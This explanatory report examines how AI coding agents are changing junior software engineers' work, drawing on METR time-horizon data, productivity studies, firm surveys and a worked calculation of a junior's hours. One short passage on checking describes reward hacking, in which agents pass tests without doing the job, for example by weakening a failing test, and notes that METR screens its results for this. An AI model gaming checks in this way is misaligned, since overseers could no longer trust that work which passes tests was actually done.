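# AI assistants and junior engineers: replacing entry-level work and the transfer of skill

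## Junior engineers, AI coding tools and the question between them

Software companies have long hired people straight from university or a coding course, given them small jobs and let them work up to larger ones. A junior engineer is someone in roughly the first three years of paid work who still needs others to set and check their work. "Engineer" in this debate nearly always means software engineer. Since the early 2020s, AI tools have taken over a growing part of those small jobs, and firms now have to decide whether to keep hiring juniors at all. Many are hiring fewer. *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026) cites research showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 is nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, though how much of the fall is due to AI remains in dispute.

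### A junior engineer's week

Most of a junior engineer's work arrives as tickets, short written descriptions of a single job. A ticket might describe a new filter for a search page or a fix for a date that displays wrongly in one time zone. The junior finds the relevant code, changes it, writes tests (small programs that check the new code by running it) and updates the documentation. One company's career ladder, *Junior Software Engineer (L2)*, lists similar duties, with well-defined tasks under clear guidance, tested code for small features and help with documentation. The work can be dull. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026), a start-up founder describes starting out as a part-time developer, writing code as told, debugging every day and testing whatever came back.

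The finished change then goes to a colleague for code review. On GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, the engineer opens a pull request, a page that shows exactly which lines would change. The page also has room for discussion and a button that merges the change into the shared code. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) distinguish several functions of this page. It groups related changes, lets a reviewer inspect them, and records who approved them and why the team accepted them. It also lets outsiders offer code. Reviewers mainly look for defects, but earlier research that Treude and Baltes cite found knowledge transfer to be an added benefit.

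For a junior, learning can be most of the value of code review. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) drew on interviews with 15 developers, most of whom had supervised or mentored juniors. The developers expected juniors to learn to appreciate code quality over time, from documentation and, more importantly, from acting on review comments. One of them asks juniors to review their own code first, as if a stranger had written it. Juniors therefore get a good deal of teaching during the week that nobody has scheduled as teaching.

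A senior engineer designs systems, reviews other people's work and answers for the result. Juniors get problems that someone else has worked out more fully. A junior might be asked to "add this filter", while a senior is told that "customers can't find what they want" and has to decide whether a filter is the answer. Holloway's *Dealing with Ambiguity*, a chapter of a career guide for programmers, distinguishes seniors by this ability to reduce uncertainty and by their accountability. Juniors sometimes blame the tester or the reviewer for missing a bug, while seniors take responsibility for the timeline and whatever reaches customers. Another of Yu and Moon's interviewees described a senior as someone who knows how the work should not be done.

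No exam separates junior engineers from senior ones. Holloway's *What Makes You a Senior Engineer?* points out that programmers need no licence, and that a senior at a tiny start-up does a very different job from one at a large public company. Researchers also define the terms differently, so findings about juniors do not all concern the same people. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, counted as junior only people with a year or less of full-time work, and as senior those with at least five years, including one in an advanced role. Yu and Moon's "juniors" were students and recent graduates who had not yet started their careers.

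### What a firm gets from a junior

The most visible return on a junior's salary is immediate output, such as fixed bugs, finished features and necessary tests. The firm may also get a more skilled engineer later, provided the junior stays. Because every ticket requires the junior to read some of the company's code, more people also come to understand the firm's own systems.

Christine Miao, a writer on engineering management, argues in *Junior Developers in the Age of AI* that the main function of juniors has always been to keep up the supply of future seniors, and that the code they write in the meantime is secondary. In her account, each company's software combines past technology choices, old decisions and local procedures, and nobody can safely change it without knowing how the parts connect. If Apple changes something in its phones, for example, a firm cannot respond unless someone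 there knows how its mobile app connects to its billing system. The people who know these things eventually quit, move, retire or die, so the firm needs others who can replace them.

An engineer who leaves takes the skill they have developed, such as debugging, to the next employer, where it is worth about as much. Local knowledge, such as why the billing system rounds prices in an odd way, is worth almost nothing elsewhere, and the old employer has to rebuild it.

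Firms seldom count these returns separately, partly because they spent almost nothing extra to get the later ones. The seniors Yu and Moon interviewed said they had developed through hands-on work that built up without anyone planning it. One did minor tasks diligently and looked up tutorials alone, and colleagues then handed over harder work. A manager comparing the cost of a junior with that of a software subscription will find this quarter's bug fixes in the records, but very little of the other returns.

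### From autocomplete to agent

The first widely used AI coding tools were autocomplete tools, which predicted the next few words or lines as the engineer typed. The engineer accepted, edited or ignored each prediction. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, released in late 2022, let the engineer ask in ordinary language for an explanation or a block of code, then copy the answer into the project and see if it ran. Both kinds of tool are coding assistants, meaning that they make suggestions while the engineer does the task.

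Given a description of a job, a coding agent reads the existing code, edits several files, runs commands and tests, and tries again when something fails. It can also open the pull request. Feng and colleagues distinguish agents from prompt-and-response tools by who acts. With a prompt-and-response tool, the programmer has to do something with the output, whereas an agent executes actions and leaves the programmer mainly to review, approve or reject them. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are agents. A brand name doesn't always show which kind of tool someone is using, since GitHub Copilot began as autocomplete and now includes an agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses a short description of the shift, from code that humans write with an agent's help to code that agents write and humans review.

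Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers hand their own real tasks to agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they worked. Developers typically began by writing down the goal, the constraints and what would count as success, often going back and forth with the AI until the plan was right. While the agent ran, some followed its reasoning and stopped it if it went astray. Others started a second agent on another job, and one reported watching YouTube. When the agent finished, developers read the changed lines, ran tests and tried the feature by hand. They corrected mistakes by prompting the agent again, or fixed them by hand when that was faster. Some then added what they had learned to a file of project instructions that the agent would read next time.

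Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found a split similar to the one Park and colleagues observed directly. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. These percentages are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the decisions by reading transcripts. Each prompt set off around ten actions, sometimes more than a hundred.

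It also closely resembles the old division of work between senior and junior engineers. One person sets a well-defined task, another carries it out, and the first checks the result and sends back corrections. The clearest difference is that the lesson ends up in a file instead of a colleague's memory.

### How firms use agents in late 2026

Use of coding agents is broad but uneven. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites an estimate, from a study of more than 120,000 code repositories, that put agent adoption at 22% to 29% in February 2026. By June, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to a company figure quoted by Treude and Baltes. Intensive use was still concentrated in a limited number of open-source projects, according to *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*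 (2026) sorted 9,428 pull requests from five agents by type of task and found that most were repetitive and well structured. Junior engineers' tickets are much the same.

Anthropic is the extreme case, and the best documented. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main product code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. People often misquote the figure as a share of engineers, an error that State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to Seldo's account of that study, the junior share of the company's engineering hires fell from 27% to 9% over roughly the same period. Anthropic sells Claude and has a strong reason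 to use it heavily, so its numbers may show where other firms are heading but do not describe the average firm today.

Human attention runs short in such a workplace. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports from the same research that an engineer or researcher there would need 424 hours to read what their own agents produce in one 168-hour week.

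This pressure affects code review first. Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, compared periods of low and high AI adoption across 22,000 developers. In the high-adoption periods, the median review time was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests went through without review. Treude and Baltes, who cite these figures, warn that the second may be misleading, because some reviewing now happens in conversations with the agent and leaves no trace on the pull request. Zed, a maker of code editors, has gone furthest by building a tool in which staff write, review and merge changes in such conversations. By mid-September, 33 people had made 570 changes to the tool's own code without pull requests.

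### Two questions that people run together

The dispute over junior engineers mixes up two questions. The first is whether AI can do tasks that juniors would otherwise be paid to do, which economists would call substitution. The second is what a firm, or the whole industry, loses if it does.

The start-up founder in Yu and Moon's study shows how far apart the two questions are. The founder's company let many of its juniors go in the second half of 2025, with "no impact whatsoever" by the founder's account. Asked what a junior could do better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won a month (well under a hundred US dollars), the founder could think of nothing. That is a firm yes to the first question. Yet the same founder also asked who was going to become the next senior, called it a serious problem, and said nobody had a solution. The two statements are consistent because Yu and Moon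 held their interviews in March 2026, at most nine months after the departures, and a shortage of experienced engineers would take years to appear.

Another interviewee, a senior at a large electronics company, could also use AI to do most of what juniors used to do. Juniors there still did much the same work and learned much the same things, with AI added. The two firms ended up in quite different positions, even though AI could do the work at both. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training programmes protect juniors at large companies. They interviewed 14 people from their own networks, and only one gave an account of this kind, so this is only a hypothesis.

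In much of the public argument, people are answering different questions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company now hires more very experienced people because "returns on intuition" have risen. Researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does that part. Clark's claim is about the work, where AI replaces some tasks and makes what experienced people still contribute more valuable. Miao accepts nearly all of this. Juniors cannot compete with AI on speed, price or quantity of code, Miao writes, but firms should hire them anyway because of what they become. Hochstein reads the Anthropic study in much the same way, arguing that agents can take over well-defined tasks but not yet a senior's judgment, and that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually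 run out of seniors.

That last step depends on a forecast. A missing generation of seniors would do little harm if agents acquire senior judgment within a few years, but it could do a great deal if they do not. A firm deciding today has to guess which will happen, and an agent's ability to close this week's tickets is of limited help in making that guess.

### Why the evidence comes from software

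Nearly all the data on these questions come from programming. The work is entirely digital, so an agent can do a whole task. It is also unusually easy to check, since tests pass or fail within minutes. Anthropic could count a session as a verified success only where the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Engineers also adopted the tools early, and they leave records. One public dataset holds 932,791 pull requests from agents, and nothing comparable exists for the first drafts of junior lawyers.

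By one measure that Anthropic used in March 2026, language models could in principle perform 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% of those in office and administrative work. The two fields differ more in how quickly people can put the tools to use and tell whether the result is right. Where mistakes surface only after years, or where the law requires supervised practice before anyone may work alone, firms may have reasons to keep their trainees that a software company does not.

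## Which parts of a junior engineer's job AI can do

A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can hand over, such as a corrected date display. A job is the set of tasks that a firm gives to one person, plus whatever else comes up during the week. A hire is the person who does that job today, will probably do a harder one in two years, and may leave before then. Because firms employ people, if an AI agent does 60% of the tasks in a job description, the manager can either give the same person other work or share the remaining tasks among fewer people.

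Even an agent that did every listed task would leave gaps. If an agent on a team of four seniors and two juniors closed every ticket the juniors would have closed, just as well and on the same day, and the juniors left, the team would close as many tickets as before. But two fewer people would read the code each week, so there would be four people to ask instead of six when a customer reported something odd. Juniors also sometimes spend a day on a ticket and find that it is unnecessary because the feature already exists under another name. And if a senior resigned, the team would have no junior partly trained to replace them.

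The seniors also get back the hours they spent explaining and correcting. If the firm can always recruit an experienced engineer when it needs one, it may not notice the gaps for years. How much the gaps matter depends partly on how well agents handle the listed tasks.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The evaluator METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks, and times them. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the point where the chance is 50% is the agent's time horizon. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the horizon, the curve has this form:

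chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when the task length *t* equals the horizon *h*. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

In METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth in a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Few junior tickets take 27 hours, so length alone no longer puts much of a junior's work beyond AI.

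The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were off by as much as people differ from one another. That would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so such errors are possible. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier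 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelance contractor would do with little knowledge of the project. The people it timed had about five years' experience on average but did not know the code. A junior engineer six months into a job has less general skill but knows much more about one firm's systems. A long time horizon is therefore strong evidence that agents can do a self-contained ticket, but weaker evidence that they can do one that depends on knowing why the billing code was written the way it was.

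An AI model that succeeds half the time can be reliable on some tasks and consistently fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model, which always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that can tell these groups apart in advance can give the first group to AI and keep the others for people.

Figures from inside the AI companies are lower than METR's results might suggest. OpenAI reported in November that its agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results vary with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 79% success rate for checks on whether a model's training is going well, but a 75% failure rate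 for complex coding on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared the 80% success horizons that OpenAI and Google record on their own work with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the in-house horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These companies' research problems are harder than a typical junior ticket, and staff probably delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which holds the success rate down. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and most of the likely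 reasons for it also apply to ordinary software work.

### Unclear requests, checking and responsibility

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score the result. Much paid work has none of these properties. For example, a ticket that reads "make the export faster" leaves open how fast is fast enough, for which customers, and whether a slower but more reliable export would do. In METR's earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

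METR tested models' judgment directly by asking them to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent model "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR has few tasks of this kind, so the rate of improvement is hard to estimate.

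Automatic scoring still needs checking because agents sometimes pass the test without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its results for this automatically and by hand, and several people then review the suspicious runs. A software company has the same problem when an agent weakens a failing test to make it pass.

Responsibility is even harder to measure. When a faulty code change stops customers from paying, an AI agent may well find the fault and reverse it. But a person has to explain the failure to the customers, decide whether to refund them, and answer to the firm for letting the change through.

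These weaknesses protect seniors more than juniors, who already rely on others to set their work, check it and take responsibility for it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Juniors differ from such a system mainly in that employers expect them to need less direction each year.

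### Expert and inexpert tasks

Who can get a job after AI takes over some of its tasks depends heavily on whether the remaining tasks are easier or harder than the ones removed. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by the MIT economists Autor and Thompson, builds a theory around this point. It treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks that the same worker must perform. The tasks that need the most training are expert, and the others are inexpert. A worker can do every task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it.

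If automation removes a job's inexpert tasks, the difficult ones remain and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks has the opposite effects. Autor and Thompson compare two office occupations that computers changed. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took training, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

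Whether a junior engineer's routine tickets count as expert work depends on the occupation one has in mind. Within software engineering, they are the inexpert part, since any senior can do them and the difficult work is deciding what to build and whether it is right. On this view, software engineering should change as accounting clerks' work did, with fewer people, better pay and a higher bar for newcomers. For someone outside the profession, though, writing working code was the expert part and took years to learn. If agents do that and people only need to describe what they want, software could open up to people with little training, as inventory clerks' work did.

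The outcome depends on whether a person can check an agent's code without being able to write it. If not, the accounting clerks are the better comparison for junior engineers. The evidence on judgment supports that comparison for now, as does the fall in the junior share of Anthropic's hires, though Anthropic is a single and unusual company. The theory also assumes that the remaining tasks stay with the occupation. This may not hold for juniors, because seniors can do everything juniors can, so a firm can give them the remaining tasks.

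### Four explanations for fewer junior hires

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) distinguish four mechanisms by which AI could lead firms to hire fewer juniors, each with its own prediction.

| Mechanism | How it works | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Higher junior productivity | AI helps juniors most, so a firm gets the same output from fewer of them | Demand for juniors falls whether their tasks are simple or complex |
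| Task substitution | AI does the simple tasks that firms usually give to juniors | Demand falls mainly where juniors do simple tasks |
| Seniorisation | Firms keep junior posts but fill them with harder work | Demand rises for juniors who already have skills that firms used to expect of seniors |
| Seniors paired with AI | Seniors delegate to AI and supervise it, instead of supervising juniors | Human oversight matters more for complex tasks, and demand for seniors rises |

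Only the first row depends on how much AI speeds up juniors compared with everyone else, which is a separate dispute. To test how much the type of task matters, Rost and Stephany ran an experiment inside a regular business survey of German firms. They mailed questionnaires to the chief executives of 11,748 firms in manufacturing and the information economy (computing, media and services such as tax advice) and got usable answers from 1,435, mostly between June and August 2026.

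Each manager imagined that their firm needed extra long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. For 730 randomly chosen firms, the tasks were standardised and clearly structured, such as data maintenance and recurring customer enquiries. For the other 705, the tasks required professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving. Managers then rated how likely their firm would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

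For simple tasks, managers' answers averaged 3.21, slightly above the midpoint. The average for complex tasks was 0.54 points lower, roughly 2.7, after adjusting for differences between firms and managers. The effect is clear, but task complexity alone explained only about 4% of the variation in answers, as managers disagreed widely for other reasons. Managers who used AI at least several times a week gave answers 0.39 points higher than other managers, though this is only a correlation. Managers rated the importance of having a person review the AI's results at 4.32 out of 5 for simple tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones.

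These results favour task substitution. If higher junior productivity were the whole explanation, the type of task should have made little difference. But managers had to choose between AI and a new employee, so the experiment could hardly detect a firm that needs fewer juniors because each one now produces more. The answers are also hypothetical, the examples came from general office work, and only 15% of the firms were in the information and communications technology sector. A junior engineer's clearly written ticket resembles the "standardised" version, but the managers were not asked about code.

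Before the imagined scenario, managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect, 63% for entry-level staff and 65% for experienced staff. For entry-level staff, 31.3% expected to hire fewer and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, the figures were 24.9% and 10.1%. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people, as the pairing of seniors with AI implies. Instead, more managers expected to cut hiring of experienced staff than to increase it, though expected cuts were less common than for entry-level staff.

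Large firms and struggling firms were more pessimistic. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected it to keep falling, 41.9% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Managers may be attributing to AI some cuts that weak sales would have forced anyway, and the survey cannot separate the two causes. It also counts firms rather than jobs, so a few firms that hire heavily could outweigh many that make small cuts.

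The experiment does not test seniorisation, but job advertisements offer some evidence for it. Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 study by Westby and colleagues, apparently the IZA labour economics institute's discussion paper *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*. It found that junior software vacancies declined relative to senior ones after the release of ChatGPT, and that employers asked for more experience and stronger problem-solving and communication skills in the junior vacancies that remained. Both changes would be expected if firms kept the junior title and moved the work up a level, but also in a weak job market, where employers with plenty of applicants can ask for more. Advertisements also describe the candidates firms want, and the people they hire may be less qualified.

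### A junior's 40 hours, with an agent

The calculation below combines these pieces using assumed hours, which anyone who knows a particular team can replace.

| Part of the week | Hours before | Agent takes | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for clear tickets | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Tests and documentation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Working out what a ticket means | 4 | 1 | 3 |
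| Giving and answering code review | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Meetings and conversations | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The agent removes 24 hours of work from the 40-hour week, but someone has to check what it produces. Let *r* be the hours the agent removes and *q* the hours of checking needed for each hour removed. The week then has 40 − *r*(1 − *q*) hours of human work. With 15 minutes of checking for each hour removed, *q* is 0.25 and the week shrinks to 22 hours. With half an hour, it shrinks to 28. If checking takes as long as the work would have taken, the agent saves no time. If the tickets are vague and the agent can handle only half as much, *r* is 12, and the week still has 31 hours of human work when *q* is 0.25.

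In the 22-hour case, a job remains, but it is part-time and consists of different work. Hands-on work on code, tests and bugs has fallen from 27 hours to 5, which removes most of the practice the job used to provide. Checking the agent's work is now the largest single task, at 6 hours. This is roughly what is meant by seniorisation.

A firm could fill the junior's week again if it has enough work waiting and trusts a junior to check the agent's code. Meetings still take 5 hours, and the old load of tickets now takes 17 of the other 35, so the same junior could handle about twice as many. If a senior has to check the code, the junior's week drops to 16 hours, nearly a third of it in meetings.

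If the firm instead lets the junior go, the junior's meetings disappear, and a senior takes on the other 11 hours of work plus 6 hours of checking. The senior also saves the time spent supervising the junior, say 4 hours a week, so the senior's workload grows by 13 hours. Three such departures would add 39 hours, almost one full-time post. The true figure is probably lower, because a senior would do the leftover work faster. But if each hour of work that AI takes over needed half an hour of checking, three departures would add 57 hours.

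On these assumptions, the firm replaces three juniors with about one additional senior and still completes every ticket. The result is sensitive to *q*, which could fall if agents made fewer mistakes or produced evidence that reviewers could check quickly. A firm can also lower *q* by reviewing less of its agents' work. The calculation then shows the same saving in hours, but the mistakes remain to be dealt with later.

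## What AI coding tools add to productivity, and for whom

The hours in that calculation were assumptions. Researchers have measured how AI tools affect engineers' productivity many times, and their results range from a 19% slowdown to a seventeenfold rise in output. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted, which tools the engineers used and where the engineers worked.

### Four things called productivity

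Productivity can mean how long a person takes to finish a fixed task, or how much code they produce in a month, which researchers count in lines, pull requests or commits (saved bundles of related changes). Other researchers count releases, the packaged versions of a program that people can install. Firms ultimately want their software to be valuable to users, and downloads and ratings are rough measures of that value.

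A coding tool can save time on a task without increasing the amount of code written, the software released or its value to customers. Suppose an agent halves the time an engineer needs to add an export button. The engineer will produce more code if they spend the freed hours on a second feature, but not if they spend them in meetings. The second feature may then wait three weeks for a reviewer, so the firm releases no more software than before. And if no customer wanted the feature, releasing it adds no value.

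The number of lines of code or pull requests can also rise when the amount of work does not. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI may write longer code that does the same thing, and that developers may split one change into several pull requests.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared several of these measures for the same people. Their data cover more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and return a pull request. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how the pair's weekly output changed. The table gives output 21 to 30 weeks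 after adoption as a multiple of the earlier level.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Autonomous agents cannot publish releases by themselves, so the last figure reflects only the other two tools. People often take up a new tool just as they start a busy period, which weakens the comparison. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of 23%. Interactive agents were associated with a rise of 109%, so busy periods explain at most a small part of that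 increase.

The gains shrink down the table because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort added to it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low: a larger pile of code does little to replace a reviewer's attention. They put the weight on incoming work at 0.75, and a gain then passes from one stage to the next like this:

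next gain = (0.75 × gain^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts multipliers of 1.54 for files (measured 1.51), 1.30 for commits (1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for projects (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). The match is partly built in, since Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to fit these measurements, and they call the model highly stylised. Still, under the model, releases would rise by less than 10% even if autocomplete produced unlimited lines of code. Agents do better than the formula predicts because they also do some of the later work, such as opening the pull request.

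The same researchers used app store data to assess value to users. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. App store data also leave out software that firms write for their own use or sell to other firms.

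### Time per task

In an early experiment, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues object that such a task is unlike most software work and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies, most of which timed people on tasks. Because the studies used different units, it converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between the groups with and without AI divided by the spread among individuals, adjusted slightly for small samples. The pooled effect was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, the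 average person with AI would do better than about 63% of people without it.

The average effect varied widely by setting, from 0.73 in laboratory studies to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The company and open-source figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they rest on three and four studies respectively, so they are weak evidence that AI had no effect there. The studies that Maier and colleagues judged less prone to bias averaged 0.08, against 0.50 for the rest, though chance could explain that gap.

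The literature search behind these figures ended on 5 December 2025. Six of the 14 studies used GitHub Copilot, and nearly all the work they describe took place before agents were common. Maier and colleagues found that the pooled effect changed little as new studies came in, and suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. That interpretation is reasonable for coding assistants, but few of the studies tested agents, so it cannot settle much about them.

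The best-known result from that period comes from the METR trial that Becker and colleagues ran between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects had strict standards and about 1.1 million lines of code each. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

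Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. People can also underestimate the gain, as participants in the web server experiment did when they estimated 35%, well below the 55.8% that Peng and colleagues measured. Because estimates can be wrong in either direction, surveys that ask engineers how much time AI saves them are a poor substitute for timing the work.

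The slowdown in METR's first trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new ones 4% less (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no change.

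METR considers these numbers unreliable, for reasons that show how hard it has become to measure time per task. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove others away. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours alone. The trial therefore lost many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI.

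Agents also made task times hard to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and then could not say how long the first task had taken. Some finished fewer of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from recent models as "material". An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found that developers finished tasks 6% faster with AI overall and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to save substantial time. This supports METR's view that the raw data probably understate the gain, because developers tended to withhold tasks they expected AI to shorten.

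### Pull requests inside companies

Randomised trials have run into problems, so the most informative evidence on agents comes from companies' own records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

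The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using Cursor or Claude Code, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising as they used them more, reaching about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It could reflect better models, other AI tools or something unrelated, so the full effect of AI lies somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times the old output.

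The records don't show people splitting their work into small pieces to game the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Gains also vary widely around the average. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing, although this may be because productive people use AI more. Output rose by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% rise could be due to chance, and it fits the slowdown METR found on large, mature projects.

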